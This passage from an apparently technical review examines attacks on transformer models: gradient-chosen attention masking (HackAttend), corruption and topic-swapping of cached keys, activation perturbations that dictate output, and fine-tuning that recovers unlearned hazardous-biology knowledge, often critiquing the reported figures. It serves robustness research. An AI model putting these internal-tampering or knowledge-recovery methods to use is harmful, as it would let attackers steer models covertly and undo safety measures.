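Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, derive a version for very small changes. Let a be the gradient of the model's output with respect to Wx. The gradient with respect to the weights is a xᵀ, which has size |a||x|. The gradient with respect to the input is Wᵀa, which has size at most ‖W‖|a|, where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector. Hence

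|∇ₓf| ≤ (‖W‖ / |x|) · |∇_W f|

A model that is insensitive to small changes in its first-layer weights is therefore also insensitive to small input changes, unless W is large or x is small. The converse is false, because Wᵀa can be zero when a is not. Ma and Ying trained networks on clothing photographs and on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates and batch sizes, and found that the two sensitivities were strongly correlated. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) extends such bounds from the first layer to all the linear layers.

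If the link between input changes and weight changes is strong, training a model to withstand weight changes should also help it against altered images. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this using sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains on unaltered images while shifting the weights in a damaging direction at each step. This raised accuracy under a standard set of input attacks from 3.4% to 25.4%, and accuracy on clean images from 76.0% to 78.7%. Adversarial training on altered images reached 52.4% or 57.5% under attack, depending on how the size of the alterations was measured in training, but clean accuracy fell to 58.3% or 64.2%.

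A simplified model in the same paper suggests why the weight-based method protects less. It has one reliable feature and many weak ones, each with an average strength of η. Adversarial training with budget ε multiplies the classifier's relative reliance on the reliable feature by η/(η − ε), while sharpness-aware minimisation multiplies it by about 1 + 2ε²/3. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, adversarial training doubles the reliance and sharpness-aware minimisation raises it by less than 0.2%. The comparison is rough because changing a weight by 0.05 is not equivalent to changing a feature by 0.05, but the effect of sharpness-aware minimisation shrinks with the square of the budget.

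### How closely an input can imitate a mask

In exact arithmetic, no input can set an attention weight to zero as a mask does, because the softmax gives every finite score a positive weight. Within a single head, the difference matters little. If a token has weight p and value v, and the weighted average of the other tokens' values is v̄, then masking the token changes the head's output by p(v̄ − v). Lowering its weight to p′ changes the output by (p − p′)(v̄ − v), which is nearly the same when p′ is much smaller than p.

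In the three-token example, masking the first token changes the output by 0.665 × (−1 − 1) = −1.33, but the verdict already flips when that token's weight drops below one half. This happens when e raised to the token's score is less than e + 1, the total for the other two tokens, so the score must fall from 2 to below 1.31, a reduction of about 0.69. Reducing the score by 5.3 lowers the weight to 0.01 and achieves more than 98% of the mask's effect. Each further tenfold cut in the weight requires reducing the score by another 2.3. In half precision (16-bit numbers), rounding gives a weight of exactly zero to any token whose score is more than about 17 below the highest.

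The main obstacle is that an attacker can't change just one attention score through the input. A mask entry affects only one pair of tokens in one head, but changing a token's key changes its score with every token that attends to it, and changing a query changes a whole row of scores. In the example, lowering the query from 2 to just under 0.96 also flips the verdict, but it lowers the second token's score too.

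Input changes also affect the attention heads jointly, because all the heads in a layer compute from the same token vectors. In BERT-base, a token enters the first layer as a vector of 768 numbers, from which the twelve heads together compute 2,304 numbers, 768 each for queries, keys and values. Even an attacker who could set the vector freely could not set all 2,304 independently. For example, suppose that one head's key is a certain number in the token's vector and another head's key is the same number with its sign reversed. If both queries are positive, any change that lowers the token's attention score in the first head raises it in the second. An attacker limited to text has even less control, because they must choose from about 30,000 fixed vectors. Replacing a word also changes its value vectors and the vector that bypasses the attention step on its way to later layers.

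Images allow finer control. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) search for small pixel changes that push the scores in all heads of a layer towards a chosen pattern, such as equal attention to every part of the image. They target the scores rather than the attention weights because the softmax weakens the gradients that guide the search. Their method moves many scores together, which is different from cutting one connection and leaving the rest unchanged.

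An input also cannot open a connection that the attention mask has closed. In a text generator, the attention weight on later words is zero for any text. An internal attacker who changes a mask entry from minus infinity to 0 lets information flow from a later word to an earlier one, which no prompt can do.

### The effect of editing a cached key

For a key in the cache, the effect on the attention score is easy to bound. If an attacker replaces k with k + δ, the score for a query q changes by q · δ/√d, where d is the length of the key vector. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so, as Hossain and colleagues show,

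|change in score| ≤ |q| · |δ| / √d

The change reaches this limit when δ points along the query or directly against it. With 64 numbers per key, a random direction typically produces about an eighth of the maximum change. This is one reason random noise is a poor guide to what an optimised edit can do.

In the three-token example, the query is 2 and √d is 1. Flipping the verdict requires lowering the first token's score by 0.69, so its key must change by at least 0.34. Setting that key to zero flips the verdict, but it differs from masking the token because the score becomes 0 rather than minus infinity. The token keeps a weight of 0.21, and the output is −0.58. If a token's score is negative, zeroing its key increases its weight.

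The bound extends to the head's output. If no score changes by more than c, the changes in the attention weights add up to at most c, so the output moves by at most c times the length of the longest value vector. In the example, this guarantees that edits below 0.165, about half the true threshold, are safe. Editing a cached value moves the output by exactly the token's attention weight times the edit.

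Hossain and colleagues go further and state that the model's next-token scores change by at most |q| times the size of the edit, with the remaining constants absorbed into that size. Those constants can't be left out. If all the value vectors in a head are multiplied by 1,000, the attention scores and the stated limit stay the same, but the head's output changes 1,000 times as much. A full bound also needs to include the matrix that combines the heads, how much each later layer can stretch a change, and the final matrix that turns hidden vectors into next-token scores. Their version for several heads includes the combining matrix but not the values or the later layers. They describe the result as a worst-case scaling rule and report that the deviations they measured were well below it.

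They also exclude optimised edits from their theory, but this isn't necessary for the attention scores, because the bound on those scores holds for every δ of a given length, however the attacker found it. The bound assumes a fixed query, but the edit also changes the queries in later layers and for later tokens.

### How steep attention can be

The one-way result needs a finite L_h, which is harder to obtain with attention. Kim and colleagues proved that standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. For any number K, there are inputs at which a small change produces an output change more than K times as large.

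Their proof uses a token whose vector is zero, which attends equally to all the tokens. Moving it slightly away from zero shifts its attention towards some tokens and away from others, and the further apart those tokens are, the more the output changes. For example, if the three tokens are the single numbers 0, R and −R, and the queries, keys and values equal the tokens themselves, the first token's output changes at a rate of (1 + 2R²)/3 as that token moves. This rate is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, and it grows without limit as R increases.

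Attention has a Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that inputs are bounded in real use because the set of possible input texts is finite. Bounded inputs are also enough for the one-way result, which needs L_h only near the input in question. But the constant is large. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds grow with the length of the text and the size of the vectors. Most transformers rescale each vector before or after the attention step, which limits its size, but rescaling a vector whose numbers are nearly equal magnifies small differences.

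The theorem concerns a worst-case rate, not any particular perturbation, as Jayasundara and colleagues acknowledge. It inspired the attack in *Corrupting Attention* and is sometimes cited as evidence that attention is easy to attack. But the steep points in the proof need a vector near zero and others that are very large, and an attacker may have no way to alter a real text or image to produce such vectors.

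Kim and colleagues gave attention a global Lipschitz constant by replacing the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key, and making each head use the same matrix for both. Their bound on this constant grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens. The bound can be adapted to attention with a fixed mask, but it doesn't cover an attacker who changes the mask, because the mask is not one of the inputs whose changes it measures.

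### Bounds for changed weights

*Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu et al., 2021) bounds how much a weight attack can change the margin, the gap between the scores of two classes. The attacker may change every weight in a layer by up to ε. In the final layer, each class score is the sum of the hidden numbers multiplied by that class's weights, so the score changes by at most εS, where S is the sum of the hidden numbers' absolute values. The margin therefore changes by at most 2εS. If 64 hidden numbers have an average absolute value of 0.5 and ε is 0.01, the margin changes by at most 0.64, so an attack on the final layer cannot change an answer with a larger margin.

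A change in an earlier layer passes through every layer above it, so its bound also includes the product of those layers' norms. When the attacker changes several layers, the bound sums their contributions, each computed from activations that the changes below have already enlarged. The bound therefore grows quickly with depth. The theorems cover feed-forward networks, with an extension to convolutional ones, but not attention.

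Tsai and colleagues used the bound as a penalty during training, together with a second penalty on the size of the weights. They tested this on a small network for handwritten digits, using projected gradient descent to attack the weights instead of the pixels. The best combination of penalties roughly doubled the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength.

This budget suits rounding errors and small edits spread over many weights better than it suits bit flips, which change only a few weights but can change them enormously. Flipping the sign of a final-layer weight w that multiplies a hidden number z changes the class score by exactly 2|w||z|, which is usually modest. But flipping the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, so a bound proportional to the largest weight change rules out almost nothing.

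## Experiments that alter attention while the text stays the same

Researchers have measured how often edits to attention masks and cached keys change the answers of BERT classifiers and text generators. The highest success rates are close to 100%, but they come from tasks on which the model often answered wrongly before any edits. Random masking alone flips most of the correct answers on those tasks.

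### How HackAttend finds a mask

Liong and colleagues trained BERT-base separately on four tasks. DREAM asks multiple-choice questions about dialogues, HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, ReClor sets logical-reasoning questions, and SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. HackAttend then looks for a damaging mask for each text:

1. Rank the layers. Mask all the heads in one layer at a time and record how much the model's output probability falls. A layer whose masking makes the answer wrong goes to the top.
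2. Take the top layer and rank its twelve heads in the same way, masking one at a time.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every mask entry, and rank the entries of the top head by it.
4. Set the top 1% of that head's entries to minus infinity.
5. Run the model with the new mask. If the answer is wrong, stop. Otherwise try the next head, and after the last head the next layer.

The full search covers all 144 heads, and a smaller version covers six heads in each of six layers. It is unclear from the published algorithm whether the masks from failed attempts stay in place during later attempts. If they do, a success late in the search reflects damage to many heads.

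Step 3 works because the gradient approximates the effect of masking a token. Masking a token with attention weight p changes the head's output by p(v̄ − v). The rate at which the output changes as the mask entry rises from 0 is −(1 − p) times that amount. Apart from the sign, the two are nearly equal when the weight is small, and the average weight in a text of 100 tokens is 0.01. The ranking holds even in the three-token example, where the weights are large. The rates there are 0.45, −0.33 and −0.12, and masking each token changes the output by −1.33, +0.43 and +0.13. Later layers can still distort the effect on the final answer.

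When a head's gradients are practically zero, HackAttend ranks its entries by attention weight instead. That ranking ignores v, so it can't distinguish a token that supports the current answer from one that opposes it. On ReClor, ranking by attention weight alone still flipped every correct answer, but it took 22.8 attempts on average, compared with 7.3 when ranking by gradient.

### Success rates and their cost

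Liong and colleagues report the following accuracies and attack success rates, all in per cent.

| Task | Accuracy without attack | Success, 1% masking, 144 heads | Success, 1% masking, 36 heads | Success, 0.01% masking, 144 heads | Success, random masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 64.7 | 98.9 | 91.2 | 72.7 | 61.7 |
| HellaSwag | 39.6 | 99.9 | 96.7 | 92.5 | 88.4 |
| ReClor | 51.8 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 84.9 | 77.9 |
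| SST-2 | 93.9 | 27.4 | 10.2 | 6.4 | 0.6 |

Nearly all of HackAttend's advantage over random masking comes from choosing entries by gradient. When Liong and colleagues picked layers and heads at random but still chose entries by gradient, the success rates were 98.9%, 99.9%, 100% and 27.3%. When they ranked layers and heads but picked entries at random, the rates were within three percentage points of random masking on every task. Steps 1 and 2 could therefore be dropped, and on HellaSwag and ReClor the search needed slightly fewer attempts without them.

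The comparison with two attacks on text, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, covers the first 100 successes of each method. On ReClor, HackAttend needed 7.3 queries and 0.6 seconds per success, compared with 170.4 queries and 1.9 seconds for TextFooler and 103.8 queries and 2.0 seconds for BERT-Attack. On DREAM, HackAttend needed 13.1 queries per success, TextFooler 90.7 and BERT-Attack 64.3. But HackAttend was the slowest on SST-2, taking 23.8 seconds per success, compared with 0.4 for TextFooler and 1.0 for BERT-Attack.

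HackAttend's query counts seem to leave out the model runs used for ranking. Ranking the layers alone takes twelve runs, more than the 7.3 queries reported for ReClor. Adding those runs, twelve more for the heads of one layer and one for the gradient gives about 32, still far fewer than the text attacks use. But the lower count is weak evidence of which kind of attack a model resists better, because HackAttend reads gradients from inside the model, while TextFooler uses no gradients and has to preserve the text's meaning.

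### How large the masks were

The masks on the multiple-choice tasks were larger than the nominal 1%. Liong and colleagues capped texts at 128 tokens, so an attention matrix has at most 16,384 entries, and 1% of that is 164. They report an average Hamming distance per altered matrix of 2,151 on ReClor, 1,222 on HellaSwag and 611 on DREAM. Repeated attempts don't explain the excess, because the distance on ReClor was the same whether the search took 7.3 attempts or 22.8.

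One possible cause is that BERT handles multiple choice by reading the passage once with each answer option. If the software took 1% of the square of the options' combined length, HellaSwag's four options of about 87 tokens each would give 1,204 entries, close to the reported figure. The same calculation gives 511 for DREAM and 2,504 for ReClor, which are further from the reported figures. SST-2 has only one text per example, and its reported distance of 9.3 is about 1% of the entries in one matrix.

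The main claim still holds despite this problem. At the nominal 0.1% setting, HackAttend cut 62 entries on DREAM, 122 on HellaSwag and 213 on ReClor, which is 1% to 2% of a matrix for a text of average length. It still succeeded in 91.2%, 98.9% and 100% of cases, respectively. At the 0.01% setting, it cut only 6, 12 and 19 entries.

### Thin margins or reliance on attention

Random masking often succeeds because the search tries many masks and stops at the first error, even though a single random mask is mostly harmless. On SST-2, where it almost never worked, it averaged 143.4 attempts, so it evidently went through nearly every head before stopping. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of 0.7% would produce the 61.7% success rate on DREAM, and 1.5% would produce the 88.4% on HellaSwag.

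Random masking would find errors most easily where the model was barely right, and the accuracy figures suggest that it often was. Suppose, as a rough model, that BERT answers some questions reliably and picks at random on the rest. Random picks would then make up 51% of the correct answers on HellaSwag (four options), 31% on ReClor (four), 27% on DREAM (three) and 6% on SST-2 (two). The success of random masking falls in the same order. The length limit may have made ReClor harder, since its inputs average 125 tokens under the 128-token cap, which probably cut off part of many passages.

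Liong and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to how much each depends on attention. In their view, a model can often judge sentiment from local keywords but must connect distant parts of the text to answer a question about a story.

On DREAM, 6 cuts chosen by gradient flipped 72.7% of answers, while random masks of 565 entries flipped 61.7%. Gradient-chosen cuts also flipped more answers than random masks on HellaSwag and ReClor. On SST-2, 9 cuts flipped only 27.4% of answers, so its resistance isn't explained by a smaller number of cuts. These figures may mean that thin margins are only part of the explanation, but they are also consistent with thin margins alone, because a nearly undecided model would be easier to flip with a few well-chosen cuts.

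Reporting success separately for confident and unconfident answers would help show whether BERT's answers on HellaSwag were close to coin tosses. Counting the wrong answers that masks correct would also help. If the answers were close to coin tosses, random masks should correct many errors as well as cause new ones. Liong and colleagues measured only the errors caused. *Back to the Question* (2026), a study of a model that reads several images at once, similarly counts both the correct answers that a mask breaks and the answers spoiled by distracting images that a mask restores.

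Older work on attention gives their explanation some support. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace kept the text fixed and searched for attention weights as different as possible from the model's own that left the prediction effectively unchanged. They found such weights for many texts. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) replies that this is easy in a two-way classifier, because its prediction is a single number, and that Jain and Wallace gave no baseline for how much learned attention varies anyway. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) trained models to imitate another model's answers while attending to different words. This worked for classification but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. These results are consistent with those two tasks depending more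 on attention, but a training method can fail for many other reasons.

### What a successful mask says about the model

As a diagnostic tool, HackAttend should reveal something about how BERT reaches its answers, but the main example from Liong and colleagues shows only that one connection affected the result, not why. The example is the negative SST-2 sentence "A wildly inconsistent emotional experience". HackAttend masked the connection from "a" to "emotional" in the tenth head of the second layer. Attention moved to "inconsistent", and the prediction became positive. Liong and colleagues conclude that the mask hid an emotional cue and pushed the model towards a less informative word. But "inconsistent" carries the criticism, so drawing more on it should, if anything, make the prediction more negative.

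Successful masks on the three multiple-choice tasks were most often in the twelfth and last layer, while on SST-2 the layers were about equally vulnerable. Liong and colleagues attribute the pattern to the last layer's role in handling long-range connections. A simpler possible explanation is that no later layer can make up for the damage. The counts also depend on the order of the search, which starts with the layers that looked most important in step 1 and stops at the first success.

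Interpretability researchers use the same operation, which they call attention knockout, to test specific hypotheses about where information travels. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) identifies heads that seem to link a cultural identity to an item associated with it, then cuts that link. As controls, it cuts the link to an identity not associated with the item, and repeats the original cut 100 times in randomly chosen heads from the same layers. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks ten kinds of connection across the same four-layer windows to compare their effects. HackAttend's random masks show that the choice of entries matters, but without a prediction about which words the model should need, they can't show that it relied on those words for their meaning.

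Blocking attention to part of the input removes less information than it seems to, even when the blocked connections are well chosen. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) explains that early layers copy a question's content into the tokens that follow it, so a final token that can no longer attend to the question can still get its content from those later tokens. HackAttend removes even less, since in the simplest case it masks a few connections in one head out of 144. When such a mask flips an answer, the information is probably still in the network, and the altered head probably either changed the ranking of answers that already had similar scores or passed on a misleading signal.

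Nobody appears to have independently replicated HackAttend's success rates. Liong and colleagues tested only BERT-base in these experiments, and they lacked the computing resources to test large language models. Other studies have found that knockouts change the answers of decoder models, which generate text, but those studies chose connections by their meaning and didn't search for the most damaging ones. How often a HackAttend-style search would succeed against a current model is unknown.

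### Corrupting cached keys

An attacker can also change attention in a text generator by editing the cached keys, as Hossain and colleagues did with noise, rotations and zeroing. They consider attacks through compromised servers, but hardware faults may also let an attacker tamper with the cache. *CacheTrap* (2025) flips one bit of a cached value, and *BlockJack* (2026) corrupts the record of which cached blocks belong to which request.

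Hossain and colleagues report their largest effects on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are phrases in a given passage. The F1 score measures the overlap between the model's phrase and the correct one, here on a scale from 0 to 100. All edits in the table are at the third layer, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

| Edit | SST-2 accuracy (%) | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 77.4 |
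| Noise, σ = 1 | 88.0 | 65.4 |
| Noise, σ = 3 | 75.5 | 13.3 |
| Noise, σ = 5 | 69.5 | 7.2 |
| Half the entries set to zero | 90.0 | 63.0 |
| 80% of the entries set to zero | 89.5 | 67.1 |

At the strongest noise, SQuAD loses 91% of its score and SST-2 loses 24%. As with HackAttend, scores fall more on question answering than on sentiment classification. Part of the gap comes from how the tasks are scored, because guessing gets about half of the SST-2 sentences right but scores close to zero on SQuAD. If we count only the accuracy above 50%, SST-2 loses 52%, still less than the loss on SQuAD. SQuAD passages are also much longer, about 150 tokens against 20, and one wrong word in the middle of an answer can spoil the rest of it.

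The noise in these tests was very strong. Hossain and colleagues list σ values from 0.01 to 0.2 in their setup, but the headline results used noise 5 to 25 times the highest of these. If a key has 64 numbers, noise with σ = 5 adds a vector of length about 40. An optimised edit with a limit of 2 lowered SST-2 accuracy only to 90.5%, but the edit and the noise differed in size, so we can't tell whether optimising helped. The zeroing results are also odd, because zeroing 80% of the entries hurt SQuAD performance less than zeroing half.

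Small differences in the SST-2 column mean little. Every reported accuracy is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests a sample of 200 of the validation set's 872 sentences. In a sample that size, the drop from 91.0% to 90.5% is a difference of one sentence.

It is also unclear how many of the experiments involved a cache. Hossain and colleagues don't name the model behind the SST-2 and SQuAD results. In further tests on SST-2 they used DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT that reads the whole text at once, so it normally has no key-value cache. They describe one of those tests as adding noise to the attention and feed-forward weights. Its results conflict with those of another test: medium-strength noise at the third layer lowered DistilBERT's accuracy by 0.02 in one table and by 0.40 in the other. GPT-2 Medium, which uses a cache, lost almost no accuracy at any strength tested.

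Another check raises doubts about whether the edits always took effect. Hossain and colleagues list three measurements to test their bound on the change in next-token scores. In two, the recorded size of the edit is zero, but the scores changed by 0.13 and 0.14. In the third, the edit had a size of 6.16 and the scores changed by 0.14. The bound allows no change when the edit is zero, so either the recorded sizes are wrong or most of the change has some other cause.

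Hossain and colleagues also tested three defences on MRPC, a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing: clearing the cache periodically, masking random parts of it, and averaging attention over time. Under attack, LLaMA-2 7B and GPT-2 Medium scored 60.0% with no defence and with each of the three. Gemma-7B scored 0.0% throughout, which they attribute to a mismatch between its tokens and the task's labels. They call the defences promising, but the attack had not lowered the scores, so the test could not show whether the defences restore performance.

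The same problem affects their tests on agents, which use a language model to plan and act in several steps. With a small model, Phi-3 Mini, one agent completed 33.3% of its tasks and another completed none, both with and without corrupted keys. Hossain and colleagues suggest that feedback from the environment makes agents more resistant, but an agent that fails every task can't do worse under attack. They also warn that the attacks were mild and that a low starting score can hide damage.

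A retrieval test measured how well a model's answers matched the passages it had looked up. Corruption after the retrieval step lowered the score from 0.325 to 0.287, while corruption of the query or the final generation step changed it by less than 0.01. But the paper describes the three conditions as corruption of the query, corruption of the retrieved context and, at the generation step, adversarial instructions. These sound more like changes to text than to cached keys, which would make them input-space attacks.

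### Overwriting the cache with another topic

Random noise degrades a model's answers without steering them toward a particular topic. *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* describes History Swapping, a cache-overwriting attack that is meant to steer answers toward a chosen topic. The experiment prompted four Qwen 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to explain how to extract espresso. The attack replaced cache entries with ones from the same model's run on the life cycle of a star.

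The tests varied the target length of the text, when the swap happened (20%, 40% or 60% of the way through) and the share of recent entries replaced (25%, 50% or 75%). The swap covered every layer, the first quarter of the layers or the last quarter. Of the 324 configurations, 64 produced a clear change of topic, and all 64 swapped every layer.

The study reports a success rate of about 20%, but two thirds of the configurations were partial swaps, which never worked. The other 108 were full-layer swaps, so those succeeded 59% of the time. Their success rate differed little between models, from 14 of 27 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 18 of 27 for the 14-billion-parameter model. It varied more with target length: 42% at 1,024 tokens, 78% at 2,048 and 58% at 4,096.

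The partial swaps failed, which suggests that the untouched layers hold enough information to keep the model on its subject. The study tested nothing between a quarter of the layers and all of them, so it is unknown how many an attacker needs to swap. Partial swaps did have smaller effects. When the 14-billion-parameter model had reached item 8 of a numbered list, a swap in the last quarter of its layers made it write items 6, 7 and 8 again. The same swap in the first quarter left the list intact.

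A larger overwrite was not always more effective. In one set of runs, the 8-billion-parameter model was set to write 2,048 tokens, with the swap 40% of the way through. Replacing 25% of the cache entries had no visible effect for about 800 tokens, and then the model began writing about stars. Replacing 50% made it repeat "1000" until it reached the limit. Replacing 75% made it switch to stars immediately, but it still produced a summary table about coffee near the end. The swap always replaces the most recent entries, so the original question stays in the cache, and the model can apparently return to it. Qwen 3 builds each token's position into its key, so the copied keys may also carry the wrong positions, which could contribute to breakdowns like the one at 50%.

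All the runs used the same two topics, with one run per configuration and the models' default settings for choosing words, so chance may explain some of the differences between neighbouring configurations.

The algorithm copies entries from the beginning of the star run, which starts with the attacker's prompt. In effect, the swap replaces the model's latest sentences with a second request and part of its answer. An attacker who inserted the same text into the conversation might redirect the model just as well. The study doesn't test this, so although it shows that a cache edit can change the topic invisibly, it doesn't show that models are easier to redirect through the cache than through their input.

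## Experiments that attack the same model from the input and from the inside

Two studies have each attacked language models both through the input and from the inside. Fort found that an attacker who controls one token's activation vector in a small model can dictate about 200 times as much output as one who chooses a single token, largely because a vector holds many more bits. Che and colleagues tried to recover suppressed knowledge from 65 models and found that retraining the weights almost always worked at least as well as the best prompt. The success of internal attacks also helps predict how well prompts will work, but less than the headline figures suggest.

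### Dictating text through activations

Fort mostly used Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Each run starts with a context of random tokens and a target of *t* more random tokens that the model should produce next. The attacker may add any vectors to the embeddings of the first *a* context tokens, just before the first transformer layer. A gradient search adjusts these vectors for 300 steps to make the target more probable. Fort repeats this with increasingly long targets to find *t_max*, the length at which the model gets half of the target tokens right.

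The result is close to a straight line:

t_max = κa

The constant κ is the number of output tokens the attacker gains per controlled token. It is 24 for Pythia-70M. On Pythia-1.4B, controlling 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens gave t_max values of 124, 262, 511 and 910.

Fort also let the attacker change only a fraction f of the numbers in each vector, or required one perturbation to work on n different contexts at once, each with its own target. Both restrictions reduce control about as much as simple counting predicts:

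t_max = κfa/n

When a single vector had to work in eight contexts, for example, it controlled about 17 tokens in each, or 134 in total. Fort gives two values of κ for Pythia-1.4B: 119 from a fit to the runs that varied only a and n, and 128 from a fit that also included the runs that varied f.

One demonstration used the context "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =". Changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers in the first token's vector made the model answer "turtle", and changing all 1,024 made it recite a 40-token poem. The altered token doesn't have to be near the output. On Pythia-70M, putting up to 100 unaltered tokens between the altered token and the output made no visible difference, and with 2,000, one vector still controlled about 8 output tokens.

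Half of the tokens come out wrong in targets of length t_max, so Fort's description of the attacker as determining the output exactly is too strong at that length. The test is also lenient because it supplies the correct earlier tokens before checking each target token. In real generation, a wrong token becomes part of the text and can cause errors in later tokens.

### Counting control in bits

Fort attacked Pythia-70M by replacing tokens. The search went through the first a positions of a 40-token context in order, tried every vocabulary token at each position, and kept the one that made the target most probable. Forcing one target token took 11.7 replacements, two took 16.7, and four took 33.4. That is 8 to 12 input tokens per output token, while a single activation vector controls 24 output tokens.

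To compare the two attacks fairly, Fort converts both to bits. Choosing one of Pythia's 50,304 tokens takes log₂ 50,304 = 15.6 bits, and setting one activation vector in Pythia-70M takes 8,192. The number of input bits that the attacker must control per bit of output is then

activations: 8,192 / (24.2 × 15.6) = 21.7

tokens: (8.3 × 15.6) / 15.6 = 8.3

The figure of 8.3 tokens is Fort's weighted average of the three token experiments. The activation attack is about 200 times as powerful as the token attack per position, but weaker per bit by a factor of 2.6, or 1.9 if we use the 11.7 tokens needed for a single target. Fort thinks tokens are more efficient because the model learned from tokens and never saw arbitrary vectors in training.

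Fort takes the rough agreement as support for a general theory of adversarial examples, in which models are vulnerable because attackers control many more dimensions of the input than the output has. For example, an ImageNet picture has 150,528 numbers, while the classifier chooses among only 1,000 labels. Language models let Fort test the opposite case, where the output has more possibilities than the part of the input under attack. A deterministic model can't produce more distinct outputs than it receives distinct inputs, so an attacker who controls 8,192 bits can dictate at most about 525 arbitrary tokens. The attacks reached about a twentieth of that limit.

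The per-bit comparison depends heavily on how many bits one counts per activation. If Fort had stored the same activations as 32-bit numbers, the figure of 21.7 would have doubled, though the model would have behaved almost identically. If only about six bits of each number affect the output, the two attacks are equally efficient. The token figure is also uncertain, because a search that fixes one position at a time can miss better combinations. A more thorough search might find an attack that uses fewer than 8 tokens.

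Fort calls the number of input bits per output bit surprisingly constant across models, but it varies by more than a factor of three.

| Model | Numbers per vector | Output tokens per controlled vector (κ) | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25.0 |
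| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27 | 28.9 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 26.8 |

Pythia-1.4B and Microsoft's two Phi models have vectors with the same number of dimensions, yet their κ ranges from 43 to 128. Something about the models' training or design must therefore also affect κ.

The set-up also gives the attacker unusual freedom, because the perturbation can be any size. In the "turtle" example, four of the 25 numbers moved by more than 5. In most runs the attacker controlled every token of the context, so there was no original prompt to preserve. This is closer to writing a new prompt, with far more options than the vocabulary offers, than to slightly changing an existing one. All the detailed experiments perturb the embeddings, so they don't show how much control an attacker would have deeper in the network. It is harder to make the model produce random targets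 than ordinary prose, but successes with random targets are little evidence of whether an attacker could make it produce something harmful.

A later version, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025), presents the laws as upper bounds on a model's susceptibility. They are upper bounds only because real attackers rarely have this much access. For an attacker who does, a 300-step search gives a lower bound, because a longer search may find more.

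### The same test on newer models

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, ran nearly the same experiment to study text compression. They placed one free vector in front of a text and optimised it until the model could reproduce the text, stopping after at most 5,000 steps. They required the model to get 99% of the tokens right, compared with half in Fort's experiment.

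From one vector, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens of text from books, or 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. It could reproduce more text from books because it can predict some of that text without the vector. Even under the stricter standard, the older models did better than in Fort's tests. Pythia-160M reproduced 65 tokens of random words, compared with Fort's κ of 36, and Pythia-2.8B reproduced 141, compared with 105. The longer search probably explains part of the difference, and random words are also easier to reproduce than random tokens.

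For random words on Llama-3.1-8B, one estimate is about 14 input bits per output bit, compared with the 15 to 25 that Fort found for Pythia. The input is a vector of 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits, and Kuratov and colleagues measured that it removed 4,541 bits of the model's uncertainty about the text. Fort's conversion instead counts each of the 792 tokens as 17 bits, because the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. This gives about 5 input bits per output bit, which would suggest that newer models are far easier to control. But it overcounts the output bits, because the random texts consist of dictionary words, which often split into several tokens, and the later pieces of a word are easy to guess from the first.

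By that measure, Llama-3.2-1B also needs about 14 input bits per output bit, while Pythia-1.4B needs about 30 with vectors of the same length. An attacker who sets the vector therefore has about twice as much control over the newer model. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that better training lets a model use more of a vector's capacity. If so, attacks through activations may get stronger as models improve, even if the vectors stay the same length.

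The number of tokens a model could reproduce still grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens. The effect doesn't depend on attention either, since Mamba-1.4B, a language model without attention, reproduced 512 tokens of book text from one vector, as many as Llama-3.2-1B did.

Searches from different random starting points also found very different vectors for the same text. This redundancy uses up some of the vector's capacity, which helps explain why an attacker needs many input bits per output bit. It would also make such an attack hard to block with a list of known bad vectors.

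### Recovering suppressed knowledge

To avoid answer-forcing, Che and colleagues designed each attack to work on many questions instead of fitting it to particular outputs, as Fort did.

The experiments applied eight "unlearning" methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These methods train a model to lose a body of knowledge, in this case hazardous biology, while keeping its other abilities. Multiple-choice questions tested the models' knowledge of hazardous biology. Eight snapshots from each training run, plus one model released by other researchers, made 65 models.

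Two of the five input attacks used gradients to search for tokens to add to the prompt. A third searched for additions guided by how probable the added text was, a fourth searched by having another language model propose additions, and the fifth was a hand-written prompt. Two of the six internal attacks perturbed activations, one at the embeddings and one at a hidden layer. The other four changed weights. One deleted the least important weights, one fine-tuned the model on unrelated text, and two fine-tuned it on biology texts, one by updating all the weights and the other by training only small added matrices.

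The table gives accuracy for the best snapshot from five of the methods. Guessing would score about 25%. The last column gives conversation quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Before attack (%) | Best input attack (%) | Best internal attack (%) | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
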